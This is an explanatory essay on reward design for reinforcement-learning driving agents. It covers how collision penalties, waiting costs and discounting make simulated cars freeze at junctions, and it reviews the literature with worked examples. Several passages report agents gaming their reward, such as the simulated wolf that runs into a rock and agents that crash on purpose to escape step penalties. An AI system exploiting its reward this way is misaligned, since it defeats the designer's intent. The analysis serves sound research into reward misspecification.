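# Collision penalties in reinforcement-learning driving, and agents that refuse to enter a junction

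## Reinforcement learning for driving and the collision penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Researchers who train driving agents this way usually include a negative reward for crashing, called the collision penalty. A large penalty, meant to make the agent drive carefully, sometimes makes it stop at the entrance to a junction and stay there.

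Cao and Yun (2022), in *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving*, set up a typical case in highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. A car approaches a busy two-lane roundabout from the south. It has to leave by the second exit, to the north, and get at least 10 metres past it within 13 seconds. Traffic already in the roundabout has priority. The agent receives +1 for arriving, −1 for a collision, +0.5 for driving at top speed and −0.05 for each lane change.

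The state is the traffic situation at a given moment. The agent usually sees only part of it. Here it sees seven numbers for each nearby vehicle, which describe the vehicle's presence, position, velocity and heading. An action is one of the agent's choices: move to the left lane, move to the right lane, speed up, slow down, or carry on as before. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation, and training changes that rule. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

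Most designers give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, a number just below 1, once for every time step of delay. Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, used a factor of 0.99 at an intersection without traffic lights. Their episodes lasted at most 80 steps, or 20 seconds at four steps per second. A reward 20 seconds away was therefore worth about 45% of the same reward received immediately.

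A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a given situation onwards if it keeps to its policy. One common version gives a separate estimate for each action, so an agent at the give-way line has one number for going and another for staying. The agent learns these estimates from experience, and it gets experience of an action only by taking it. It therefore has to explore, which means trying actions that currently look inferior. In a common scheme, which Xie and Liu used for one of their four learning methods, the agent takes the best-rated action most of the time and a random one occasionally. At a roundabout, exploring means pulling out into traffic, which the agent does badly at first.

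### The parts of a driving reward

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sort the terms in driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest safety term is a fixed collision penalty (C), which the designer picks by hand. A fixed C is the same for a scrape in a car park as for a crash at speed, so some designs increase it with speed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) multiplies the penalty by one plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second, which doubles it at 10 m/s. Abouelazm and colleagues also point out that a hand-picked penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other reward terms. For example, a penalty of 1 is mild if the reward for arriving is 10, but harsh if that reward is 0.1.

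Progress terms counter the collision penalty by encouraging the agent to proceed. The simplest is a goal reward (G) for completing the manoeuvre. An untrained agent that never reaches the exit never receives this reward, so many designers also reward progress along the way. MetaDrive, another simulator, rewards the car at each step for the distance it has covered along the lane and for its speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, according to its documentation, *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*. Other designers penalise delay, with either a small penalty at every step or a penalty for a speed of zero. For a car that stands still until the episode ends, those penalties add up to the waiting cost (W).

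Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and abrupt steering. Abouelazm and colleagues found that many designs leave comfort out.

Xie and Liu's reward has neither a goal reward nor an explicit collision penalty. At each quarter-second step it subtracts one amount for deviating from 5 m/s, which is 6 for a stationary car, and another that rises steeply as other vehicles get closer, from about 1 for a car 10 metres away to about 25 for one 2 metres away. In other rewards, a term that looks harmless can encourage inactivity. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the terms in use, a bonus for each time step without a collision, which a parked car would collect in full. It also lists penalties for failing to reach the goal, which discourage parking.

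### How an episode ends

*Microscopic Traffic Simulation by Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a car at a roundabout +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for either crashing or running out of time, so a car that never enters does as badly as one that crashes. Cao and Yun list no penalty for running out of time, so a car that waits at the line for the whole 13 seconds does worse than one that arrives but better than one that crashes at once.

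Whether a crash ends the episode also matters. If each step brings a positive reward, an agent that crashes loses the rewards from all the remaining steps. But if each step brings a negative reward, crashing prevents further losses, so an agent with no good way through may learn to crash early. *Rewards*, a page in the documentation for the highway-env simulator, gives this as the reason for forbidding negative rewards; the simulator rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The page also states that adding a constant to all rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is true only if the agent's actions cannot change the length of the episode, as they can when a crash ends it.

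In highway-env's default roundabout, the episode ends only on a crash or after 11 seconds, and there is no reward for arriving, according to *Source code for highway_env.envs.roundabout_env*. The rescaled reward is about 0.83 per step for a stationary car and 1.0 for a car at full speed, so the agent loses very little by stopping. If it crashes early, it incurs the penalty and also loses the 0.83 per step it could have collected by standing still for the rest of the episode. Cao and Yun change this set-up substantially by adding a reward for arriving.

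In some recent systems, a crash does not always end a car's run. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* ends the run after a collision with another vehicle only if the car's penalty weight is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that crashes stops where it is, and the other cars have to drive around it.

### True reward and shaping reward

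A designer can reward the agent for what it achieves or for how it goes about it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) insist on keeping the two apart. The true reward measures the outcomes the designer wants, such as arriving without a crash. Shaping reward is added to guide learning and does not itself measure a wanted outcome. A reward for keeping to the middle of the lane is shaping, because doing so usually goes with good driving but is not the purpose of a trip, and a good driver sometimes has to leave the middle. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and were confident that 13 used shaping. They looked closely at eight of those 13, and none stated which part of its reward was shaping and which was true reward.

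The boundary between true reward and shaping is blurred in driving, as Knox and colleagues concede, because nobody gives the designer the true objective. A penalty for standing still is true reward if lost time matters to the passenger, but shaping if the designer added it only to get an overly cautious car moving. Even the collision penalty, which covers something everyone wants to avoid, becomes shaping when a designer lowers C because the car refuses to move, since C then no longer measures how bad a crash is. The trained agent will take risks according to the lower penalty unless someone raises it again.

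### Why entering a junction is the hard case

Abouelazm and colleagues observe that risk rises as soon as a car starts moving, but the car has to move to reach its goal. At a junction, this conflict is sharpest at the give-way line, where stopping is legal, often correct, and very easy. In the default highway-env roundabout, the agent makes one decision per second and chooses among target speeds of 0, 8 and 16 m/s. The car starts at 8 m/s, so choosing "slower" once sets its target speed to zero, and it will then stop and stay stopped as long as it doesn't choose to accelerate. Getting round requires several good decisions in a row among cars travelling at about 16 m/s.

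The simulator also makes stopping safer than it would be on a road. Cao and Yun warn that a car that freezes in real traffic can cause a chain of rear-end collisions. The default roundabout code places three other vehicles in the ring and one on the eastern approach, but none on the southern approach, where the learner starts, so no car comes up behind it. An agent that stops short of the ring in this simulation is very unlikely to incur the collision penalty, and the reward does not account for the queue that would form behind a real car.

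### Waiting, over-caution and refusal

A car stopped at a roundabout may be right to wait, and driving tests for humans have long had to distinguish correct waiting from undue hesitation. Under *Annex 6*, the British marking guide for driving examiners, a candidate who does not proceed "when it is safe and correct to do so" commits a driving fault, and one who stops and waits when it is safe and reasonable to go commits a serious fault. According to the guide, hesitation is unlikely to be dangerous in itself unless it encourages other road users to put themselves at risk.

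The same distinctions apply to simulated drivers. Waiting is justified while there is no safe gap. Over-caution means passing up safe gaps and entering later than necessary. Refusal means not entering the junction at all during an episode in which the agent could have done so. In one test run described by Cao and Yun, the car was severely over-cautious. It stayed more or less where it was when entry seemed safe, and finally moved forward once the roundabout was completely clear, shortly before time ran out.

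Statistics seldom separate cars that refuse to enter a junction from cars that enter too late to finish or are blocked by other traffic. Cao and Yun calculate their freezing rate by subtracting the collision rate and the success rate from 100%, so it includes every episode that ended in neither. In their intersection scenario, other vehicles sometimes crashed into one another and closed the road, and the learner could only wait there until the time-out. The freezing rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of refusal, and the gap between the two depends on the traffic.

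The words "could have entered" are also hard to apply to an agent that still crashes in half its attempts, because a gap that suits a competent driver may be too risky for it. Such an agent is hesitating unduly by the examiner's standard, even though waiting may give it a higher expected return.

### The puzzle

Designers raise the collision penalty to get safer driving, and there is evidence that a larger penalty does make drivers more cautious. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* draws each car's penalty weight at random and describes a population in which some drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else while others largely ignore them. *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adjusts the crash penalty to control aggressiveness, with a smaller penalty for a more aggressive driver. It also imposes a time limit, expressly to prevent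 overly cautious driving.

An agent can avoid the collision penalty by entering the junction skilfully or by not entering, and not entering is much easier to learn. A higher C lowers the expected return of every attempt that might end in a crash but does not change the return from standing still. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward that taught the car to avoid collisions also made it too conservative, and the remedy was to reward speed as well. At a junction, the same tendency can make the agent refuse to enter. How large C must be to cause this depends on G, W and the collision probability (p), which is the chance that an agent with its present skill crashes when it tries to enter and cross.

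Because refusal can depend on the agent's present skill, there are two possible explanations for a car that will not enter a junction. Refusal may be optimal under the reward, meaning that no policy available to the car would earn more by entering. More training then won't help, and the designer has to change the reward or the task. Alternatively, a policy that enters and earns more may exist, but the agent never found it because its early attempts ended in crashes and it stopped trying before it learned to drive. Knox and colleagues describe this second case when they grant that a heavy penalty could lead an algorithm to "correctly learn that its current policy is not safe enough for driving" and then get stuck at not moving.

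Faulty learning and a faulty reward can produce the same motionless car and the same freezing rate. Telling them apart requires knowing what a competent driver would earn under the same reward. Xie and Liu gave a search procedure full access to the simulator's rules, had it look for the best sequence of actions from each starting position, and measured how far the trained agents fell short of the result. This was feasible because their cars are points and the other traffic moves at constant speed. If such a reference solution enters the junction where the trained agent stays out, the learning is at fault. If the reference solution also stays out, the reward is probably at fault, but this is less certain because a search can miss a good solution.

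Training a second agent under the same rewards can also show that freezing is not the best policy. Cao and Yun trained another version of their hesitant roundabout driver this way, using a network better suited to picking out the relevant vehicles. It arrived far more often and crashed slightly less. The rewards therefore did not make standing still the best policy in that roundabout, and the first agent froze at least in large part because it had failed to learn a better one.

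## When refusing to enter earns the most reward

Suppose a car at the give-way line has a single chance to enter. If it goes, it either crosses and receives G, with probability 1 − p, or crashes and loses C, with probability p. If it stays where it is, it receives nothing. The expected return from entering is

(1 − p)G − pC,

which is above zero only if p is below G/(G + C).

With G = 1, this threshold is 50% at C = 1, 9.1% at C = 10 and 0.99% at C = 100. An agent that crashes in one attempt out of 20 should therefore enter under a penalty of 10 and stay out under a penalty of 100, even though its driving skill is the same. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to G, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it. Knox and colleagues use the term "indifference point" for the crash risk at which driving and not driving earn the same reward. A policy that crashes more often than that ranks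 below one that refuses to drive.

The same rule applies to rewards collected along the route if G is the total reward the agent can still earn beyond the junction. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, drivers receive 0.25 for each waypoint, and the most cautious ones lose 2 for a crash at 10 m/s. Such a driver should accept a crash risk of up to 11% if one waypoint lies beyond the junction and up to 33% if four do.

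The rule also assumes that a crash ends the episode. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision, but lets a car drive on after colliding. If a crash ended the episode, the threshold would be a 57% chance of crashing. Because the car can continue, one that collides once and still arrives finishes with 0.25, more than it would get by standing still, so a car that can get through with at most one collision always earns more by entering.

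### Discounting

A crash usually happens within seconds of entering, while the reward for arriving may come much later, so a discount factor shrinks the goal reward more than the collision penalty. With a factor of 0.99, a crash after 20 steps and a goal after 100, the penalty keeps 82% of its original value (0.99^20) and the goal reward keeps 37% (0.99^100). At C = 10, this lowers the threshold from 9.1% to 4.3%, the same as a penalty of 22 would without discounting.

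The threshold changes because of the delay between the crash and the goal. If both came after 100 steps, it would be 9.1% again. Moving the finish line further past the junction can therefore make the agent less likely to enter, even if the reward values stay the same. Discounting also weakens any penalty for waiting. A penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 1 over 100 steps without discounting, but only to 0.63 with a discount factor of 0.99.

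Knox and colleagues calculate returns without discounting, which they regard as correct for tasks with a definite end. They treat the discount factor as an aid to learning. On this view, the agent in the example makes a mistake if it stays out at a risk of 6%, because entering earns a higher undiscounted return under the designer's reward. However, the agent maximises the discounted return, which is higher if it stays out.

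### How caution turns into refusal

A car at a roundabout normally gets more than one chance to enter, and some gaps in traffic are safer than others. A higher collision penalty makes the car pass up more gaps. The numbers in the following example are assumed for illustration.

Suppose the probability of a collision when entering a gap of g seconds is e^(−g). That is 37% for a one-second gap, 5% for three seconds and 0.7% for five. With G = 1, a gap is worth taking if e^(−g) is below 1/(1 + C), so g must exceed ln(1 + C). Also suppose that gap lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 seconds, so short gaps are common and long ones rare. About 6.5 gaps then arrive in 13 seconds, the time limit in Cao and Yun's roundabout.

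| C | Highest acceptable risk | Shortest acceptable gap | Share of gaps that long | Chance of at least one in 13 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.7 s | 71% | over 99% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.4 s | 30% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 4.6 s | 10% | 49% |
| 1000 | 0.10% | 6.9 s | 3% | 19% |

Each tenfold increase in the penalty adds only about 2.3 seconds to the shortest acceptable gap, but longer gaps soon become scarce. At C = 1000, the agent would still enter if a seven-second gap came. In about four episodes out of five, none comes before time runs out, so the car stays at the line for the whole episode.

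The table slightly overstates how often the best policy enters, because it assumes the agent takes any gap with a positive expected return. The best policy would skip a mediocre gap early on because a better one may follow. If exactly six gaps are coming and C = 10, the best policy, worked out backwards from the last gap, requires at least 3.3 seconds at the first gap and 2.4 at the last. It enters in about 81% of episodes, compared with 88% for an agent that takes any gap with a positive expected return.

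A car that accepts only very safe gaps can fail to cross a busy road in most attempts, even if it almost always gets across quiet ones. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) simulated junctions without traffic lights and compared learned drivers with a hand-written rule. The rule was based on time to collision, the time until an approaching car would reach the junction at its current speed. For each scenario, they used the lowest safety margin that produced no collisions in 10,000 trials. The car following this rule got across in at least 99.4% of trials in four scenarios with light traffic, but in only 39.2% on a six-lane road with denser traffic, where it often waited until the road was completely clear and ran out of time. No reward shaped the rule, so the experiment doesn't directly test the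 effect of collision penalties.

### When crashing beats waiting

So far, waiting has carried no penalty. Many designers do penalize it, partly because a penalty for every step can speed up learning. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) cites a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of an agent that starts with all its value estimates at zero in a task without randomness. If the only reward comes at the goal, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a penalty for every step, it grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states, because the agent avoids actions it has already tried and so explores more systematically.

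With a penalty for waiting, a car that stands still until the end receives −W instead of zero. A car that crashes at once receives −C. If W is larger than C, crashing at once earns more reward than waiting, so the designer has to set C above W.

If a car has any chance of crossing and the crossing carries no time penalty, an attempt earns more on average than a deliberate crash because it might succeed. If W is also greater than C, the agent becomes reckless, since attempting to cross is better than waiting until the end however high the collision risk. When the crossing takes long enough, though, a deliberate crash becomes the best option. If the time penalties on the way add up to K, this happens when K is greater than (1 − p)(G + C).

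*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four states, in which every move carries a penalty of 1 and reaching the goal earns no bonus. With fully reliable actions, the agent can reach the goal in two moves or step straight into an unsafe state that ends the episode. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is 1, the best policy is to enter it every time. Going to the goal is better only when that penalty exceeds 2, the total penalty for the two moves to the goal.

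A well-known textbook exercise has the same structure. In the version described in Czech Technical University's *Grid-world ad Russell*, an agent moves around a small grid with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo show how the best policy depends on the penalty per step. With a penalty of 0.04, the agent takes a long detour to avoid slipping into the bad exit. Above about 1.63, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one.

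Learning agents have done this too. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes a simulated wolf that received +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock and −0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf ran into the rock. This loses less reward than a failed chase of more than ten seconds, but a successful chase would have to last more than 110 seconds to score worse than the rock. The designers trained the wolf for longer and it eventually learned to catch the sheep, so hitting the rock had been the better choice only while it could not yet hunt.

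Some driving rewards also penalise certain crashes less than waiting. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) deducts 10 from a car's reward if it takes too long to make progress. For a crash, it deducts 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second, so any crash below 9 m/s has a smaller penalty than the time-out. A car pulling away from a give-way line is slow, and a crash at 4 m/s would bring only half the time-out penalty. This comparison uses only the reward values and is not evidence that the trained car crashed on purpose.

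An agent that always crashes may be doing so to save time, or it may have failed to learn the task. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm must reach a target without touching a set of pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and one version of the agent ended up colliding every time. The final reward function subtracts 0.2 for a collision and 0.05 for each step, so four steps reduce the reward as much as one collision. If the preliminary runs used similar values, the arm may have been colliding to avoid further step penalties. The paper calls the collapse a failure to learn, and the collision rate fits either explanation. In the main experiments, the arm can pass through a pillar, with a penalty for each step inside, and a collision no longer ends the episode early.

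### The range of workable penalties

A waiting cost also makes entering more attractive. The agent now compares (1 − p)G − pC with −W, and entering pays if p is below (G + W)/(G + C). Solving for the penalty gives an upper bound to go with the lower one:

W < C < ((1 − p)G + W)/p.

A collision penalty below this range is smaller than the penalty for waiting, and with one above it, an agent with collision probability p earns more by staying at the line. With G = W = 1, the upper bound is 5.7 for an agent that crashes in 30% of its attempts and 199 for one that crashes in 1%. For a beginner that crashes in 90% of its attempts, the upper bound is 1.2, so the designer has to choose a penalty between 1 and 1.2. The range always contains some values as long as the agent has any chance of crossing.

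Raising the waiting penalty W by 1 raises the lower bound by 1 and the upper bound by 1/p, so the range widens. For the agent that crashes 30% of the time, raising W from 1 to 5 moves the range from 1–5.7 to 5–19. However, a higher W also makes the agent accept more dangerous gaps at any given C.

The timing of the waiting penalty also matters. Isele and colleagues used G = 1, C = 10 and a penalty of 0.01 per step, with at most 100 steps per trial, so a car that never moved would accumulate a W of 1. If we ignore the few steps needed to cross, entering at the start of the trial has a higher expected reward than never entering as long as the collision risk is below 18%. Halfway through, this threshold has fallen to 14%, because the car has already incurred half of the waiting penalty whatever it does next. Near the end it is close to 9%, the threshold with no waiting penalty. A single penalty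 of 1 at the time-out would instead keep the threshold at 18% until the last moment.

Their reward also allows a rough check on how high the collision penalty C can go before never entering could become the best policy. At each decision, one of their learned drivers could only wait or go, and it could not stop once it went. On the busy six-lane road, it crossed in 98.46% of trials and crashed in 0.84%. Its average return, undiscounted and including time costs, is about 0.59 − 0.0084C, compared with −1 for a car that never moves. Never entering therefore cannot be the best policy on that road unless C is at least about 190. The hand-written rule, which crosses in 39.2% of trials and never crashes, earns about −0.46 at any penalty. Above a C of about 125, it earns more than the learned driver, even though it fails to cross in most trials.

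*Multi-agent navigation based on deep reinforcement learning and traditional pathfinding algorithm* (2020) keeps the total time penalty at or below the goal reward, so that the penalty cannot cancel out the reward for arriving. This rule does not guarantee that crashing is penalized more than waiting. The paper's collision penalty is 0.5 and its goal reward is 1, so a total time penalty of 0.8 would satisfy the rule, but the agent would lose less reward by crashing than by waiting. The design avoids this problem because its time penalty is only 0.0001 per step, which takes 5,000 steps to add up to 0.5.

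Other designs penalise waiting through a speed term. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) penalise a car on a motorway for the squared difference between its speed and a desired speed. They warn that too small a weight on this term produces a car that drives very slowly or does not move at all. They chose a weight of 0.5 by trial and error, with a penalty of 20 for a collision. If the desired speed were 20 m/s, a stationary car would lose 200 in every one-second step, ten times the collision penalty. That is far more than is needed to rule out standing still, and it puts W well above C.

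### No penalty is too large in itself

The upper bound depends on p, which reflects the driver as well as the junction. Knox and colleagues similarly argue that a collision weight's ability to discourage crashes without also discouraging driving depends on how well the current policy performs. In the gap example, with a penalty of 1000, the agent found an acceptable gap in 19% of episodes. Suppose a better driver faces a risk of e^(−2g), so that a two-second gap is as safe for it as a four-second gap is for the original agent. At the same penalty, it needs a gap of only 3.5 seconds, which it finds in about 72% of episodes.

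As p approaches zero, the upper bound grows without limit. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a result of this kind for systems without randomness. They consider starting points from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. If a system that can no longer avoid failure always fails within a bounded time, then above some finite penalty every optimal policy avoids failure and earns as much as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does not reduce what these policies earn, because they never incur it.

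The minimum penalty in their theory depends on the rest of the reward. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 per second while falling off. With their settings and a fall of one second, the penalty for hitting the ground has to exceed about 4.4 to keep the robot on the shelf. If the fall takes three seconds, the figure is about 39, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. Penalising safe behaviour can also raise the minimum, so a designer who adds a penalty for waiting at a give-way line may have to raise C as well.

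At a real junction, other drivers are unpredictable and hardly any entry is free of risk. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over to uncertain systems if some policy can still guarantee avoiding failure. If none can, they expect penalties to make the learned policy worse. A junction with a time limit falls between these cases, since waiting at the line is safe in most simulators but crossing carries some risk. A policy that is certain to avoid failure therefore stays out unless a risk-free gap appears.

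A similar problem affects the work of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who derive a penalty beyond which the best policy always minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state. They compare only policies that are sure to reach some end state, which excludes an agent that waits forever. But many driving simulators end the episode after a fixed time. If the time-out counts as a safe ending and every attempt to cross carries some risk, the policy with the fewest collisions is never to enter the junction, so any penalty beyond their threshold would make refusal the best policy.

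### From the formula to a trained agent

These formulas don't give a value for p, which has to be measured in experiments. It changes with the traffic, the car's view of the road and the stage of training. It can also change with C, because a higher C may lead the agent to choose safer gaps and collide less often. A high collision rate in one trained driver therefore does not prove that refusal is optimal.

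The formulas also describe the best policy, which a learning agent may never find. In *Fine-grained acceleration control for autonomous intersection management using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), a single agent controls every vehicle at an intersection, with no other moving obstacles. Large negative rewards for collisions made the agent too reluctant to move the vehicles, and collisions still happened. In principle, it could have sent the vehicles through one at a time, so a policy with almost no risk should have existed. With p near zero, even a very large C would not make standing still the best choice. More likely, the agent had not learned to use its control over the vehicles.

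## How an agent learns to stay put before it can drive

An untrained agent acts almost at random. At a junction it crashes far more often than it reaches its goal, so the penalties outweigh the few goal rewards. Training then makes the actions that led to crashes less likely, especially accelerating. The agent enters the junction less often as a result, and so gets less of the practice it needs to crash less.

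Many driving agents learn by a policy-gradient method, which represents the policy as a set of action probabilities. After each batch of experience, the method makes actions more probable if they turned out better than the value function predicted and less probable if they turned out worse. The difference between the outcome and the prediction is called the action's advantage.

Suppose an agent can only enter a junction or stay put. It receives 1 for arriving, loses 0.75 for a crash and gets nothing for staying, and it crashes in 80% of its attempts. If it enters half the time, 100 episodes bring 40 crashes, 10 arrivals and a total reward of −20. At first the value function predicts zero, so each crash has an advantage of −0.75, and four attempts out of five make entering less likely. The prediction then falls to the true average of −0.2 per episode. Staying put still earns zero, which is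 now 0.2 better than predicted, so training makes staying more likely.

### Why the car stops practising

In this example, entering is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = −0.4 on average. Let q be the probability of entering, set by an adjustable number θ through the standard formula q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The policy gradient, which is the slope of the expected return as θ changes, is

q(1 − q) × (value of entering − value of staying).

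At q = 0.5 the gradient is 0.25 × −0.4 = −0.10, so training lowers q. If q has fallen to 0.01 and the car has somehow become a good driver that crashes in only 11% of its attempts, entering is worth about +0.8, but the gradient is 0.0099 × 0.8, or about 0.008. This is less than a tenth as strong as the earlier gradient, even though the incentive to enter is now twice as large as the earlier incentive to stay out.

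A small gradient slows the recovery but doesn't rule it out. If each update changes θ by exactly the gradient, q, the probability of attempting the junction, takes about 270 updates to fall from 50% to 1% when an attempt has an expected value of −0.4, and about 135 to climb back when the value is +0.8. Learning to drive well is harder, because the car gets less practice as q falls. With 100 episodes per update, it makes about 770 attempts during the first 33 updates, as q falls from 50% to 10%, and only about 625 during the next 237. If its crash rate stayed at 80%, it would reach 2,500 attempts after about 20,000 updates and 5,000 attempts after nearly 450 million.

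With these rewards, entering the junction becomes better than waiting once the crash rate drops below 57%. A car will probably learn to drive if it can get its crash rate that low within a few hundred attempts, but if it needs 5,000, in practice it will never do so.

A real agent has to estimate the gradient from its own experience. At q = 0.01, more than a third of batches of 100 episodes contain no attempt to enter, so the agent learns nothing about entering from them. Many training programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. In this example, rescaling would raise the gradient from 0.008 to about 0.08, because attempts are the only source of variation. This helps a car that can already drive recover faster, but it doesn't give a poor driver any more practice.

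### Freezing in self-play

Cornelisse and colleagues describe the same process in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*. They trained cars in GPUDrive, a simulator built on real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They used self-play, in which a single policy controlled up to 64 vehicles in each scene, so every car learned among copies of itself. Each car had about nine seconds to get within 2 metres of the point where the recorded vehicle had finished. Ten times a second, it chose one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering. It earned 1 for arriving and lost 0.75 each time it collided or left the road.

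Under "ignore", one of GPUDrive's three ways of handling collisions, a car that crashes drives on and can still reach its goal, so designers usually add a penalty to discourage crashing. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that this penalty can make cars freeze. A car that moves at random is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal, so the value function may become too pessimistic and most advantages negative. The cars then become less likely to accelerate hard, and they learn to stay on the road without heading for their goals.

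Under "remove", a collision ends the car's run without a penalty, so the car loses only its chance of reaching the goal. Most advantages are then zero early in training, and the first accidental arrivals make the actions that led to them more likely. In the two-action example, setting C to zero makes entering worth +0.2 even for a car that crashes 80% of the time, so training makes entering more likely from the start. But a car with only one chance to enter would then take it at any risk short of certain collision. Cornelisse and colleagues add that removed cars may never reach some situations, and that constant restarts slow the simulation early on, when most cars crash within ten steps.

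Removal can also backfire if the reward subtracts something at every step, as may have happened with the robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*. The final version of its reward subtracts both the small penalty and the arm's distance from the target at each step. If the early runs also subtracted the distance, ending the episode would have avoided even larger penalties when the arm was far from its target.

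Under "stop", the car halts where it crashed. Cornelisse and colleagues consider this the most realistic option, but it makes learning harder because the other cars must steer around the wrecks. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* does the same, and also halts cars that leave the road or run a red light.

Cornelisse and colleagues recommend a large enough entropy coefficient to prevent freezing under "ignore". The coefficient sets the size of a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the policy, and this bonus keeps the agent trying different actions. They offer this as practical advice and report no experiment that varies the coefficient or compares the three treatments.

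Their main run shows that freezing is not inevitable. It used "ignore", the treatment they warn about, with an entropy coefficient of only 0.0001. After a billion training steps, 99.81% of cars reached their goals in 10,000 unseen scenes, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The 0.14% that neither arrived nor had an accident is an upper limit on freezing in the finished policy. Excluding the many cars that started right next to their goals, 99.40% arrived, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. Roundabouts remained difficult and made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates.

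The cars may have avoided freezing because many goals were easy to reach. Training excluded only vehicles with 2 metres or less to drive, and the maps are small, so a car moving at random would sometimes reach its goal. Early successes would be rarer at a busy roundabout, where reaching the goal takes several good decisions in a row.

### The hot stove effect

The same pattern occurs outside driving. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect. A learner that repeats whatever has worked tends to reject options that at first look worse than they are, because it stops gathering the experience that would correct its first impression. Denrell and March find that this biases learning against both risky and novel options.

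A few bad results can make a learner abandon a good option. Suppose a driver crashes in 20% of its attempts to enter a junction, with a reward of G = 1 for arriving and a penalty of C = 2 for crashing. Entering then earns +0.4 on average. If the driver tries twice and gives up when its average reward is negative, a single crash is enough to make it stop, because one arrival and one crash average −0.5. It therefore gives up 36% of the time.

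The bias appears even if the learner only tries an option less often instead of abandoning it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option with an average payoff of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. Its final estimate is −0.141 on average, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate. This happens because the extra tries correct a good start more than a bad one. An average of +1 after the first two tries shrinks to about +0.17 after ten more, while an average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after one more.

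Denrell also shows that the bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the payoffs. In the same example with a standard deviation of 5, the average estimate is −0.705. A larger collision penalty makes the payoffs from entering the junction vary more, so it should strengthen the bias.

The theory applies only in part to driving. Denrell assumes that an option's payoffs don't change, so the learner's mistake is to underestimate them. A beginner at a roundabout may judge entering correctly, because entering has a negative value for a driver that crashes in 80% of its attempts. But the beginner can't tell that entering would become worthwhile with practice. Denrell also finds that the bias disappears as the number of samples grows, and simulated drivers can collect billions of steps. More samples would correct a wrong estimate, but a car that hardly ever enters the roundabout would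 still not become a better driver.

Denrell and March find that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias, but also makes the learner stay longer with options that really are bad. For a driving agent, the obvious equivalent would be a lower learning rate. In the two-action example, halving it doubles the number of attempts the car makes before q falls to 1%. However, the same setting usually controls how fast the whole network learns, so the car's driving would also improve more slowly per attempt. A designer would have to slow down only how the car learns whether to enter, and let it learn driving skill at the original rate.

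### More exploration

The two-action example also gives an idea of how large an entropy bonus would have to be. The bonus pulls q towards 50%, while a negative value of entering pulls it towards zero. With an entropy coefficient β, the two balance where

ln(q/(1 − q)) = (value of entering)/β.

At a value of −0.4, the car still enters in about 1.8% of episodes with a coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 0.01, q, the probability of entering, would settle at about 4 × 10^(−18), so in practice the car would never enter.

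The driving studies use coefficients from 0.0001 in the GPUDrive run to 0.03. These can't be compared directly with the example, because a real agent receives the bonus at every step and its rewards may be on a different scale. Still, the example suggests that the coefficient has to suit the size of the collision penalty. If the designer multiplies C by ten without changing the coefficient, the bonus becomes much weaker relative to the penalty.

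Choosing actions at random at each step is also an inefficient way to explore a junction. Suppose a car normally stays put but picks at random from five actions 10% of the time, so it accelerates by chance in 2% of its decisions. If crossing takes four accelerations in a row, this happens about once in six million tries. The odds are much better if the car tends to keep going once it is moving. Otherwise exploration produces mostly small movements at the give-way line, and some of the cars that get further will crash.

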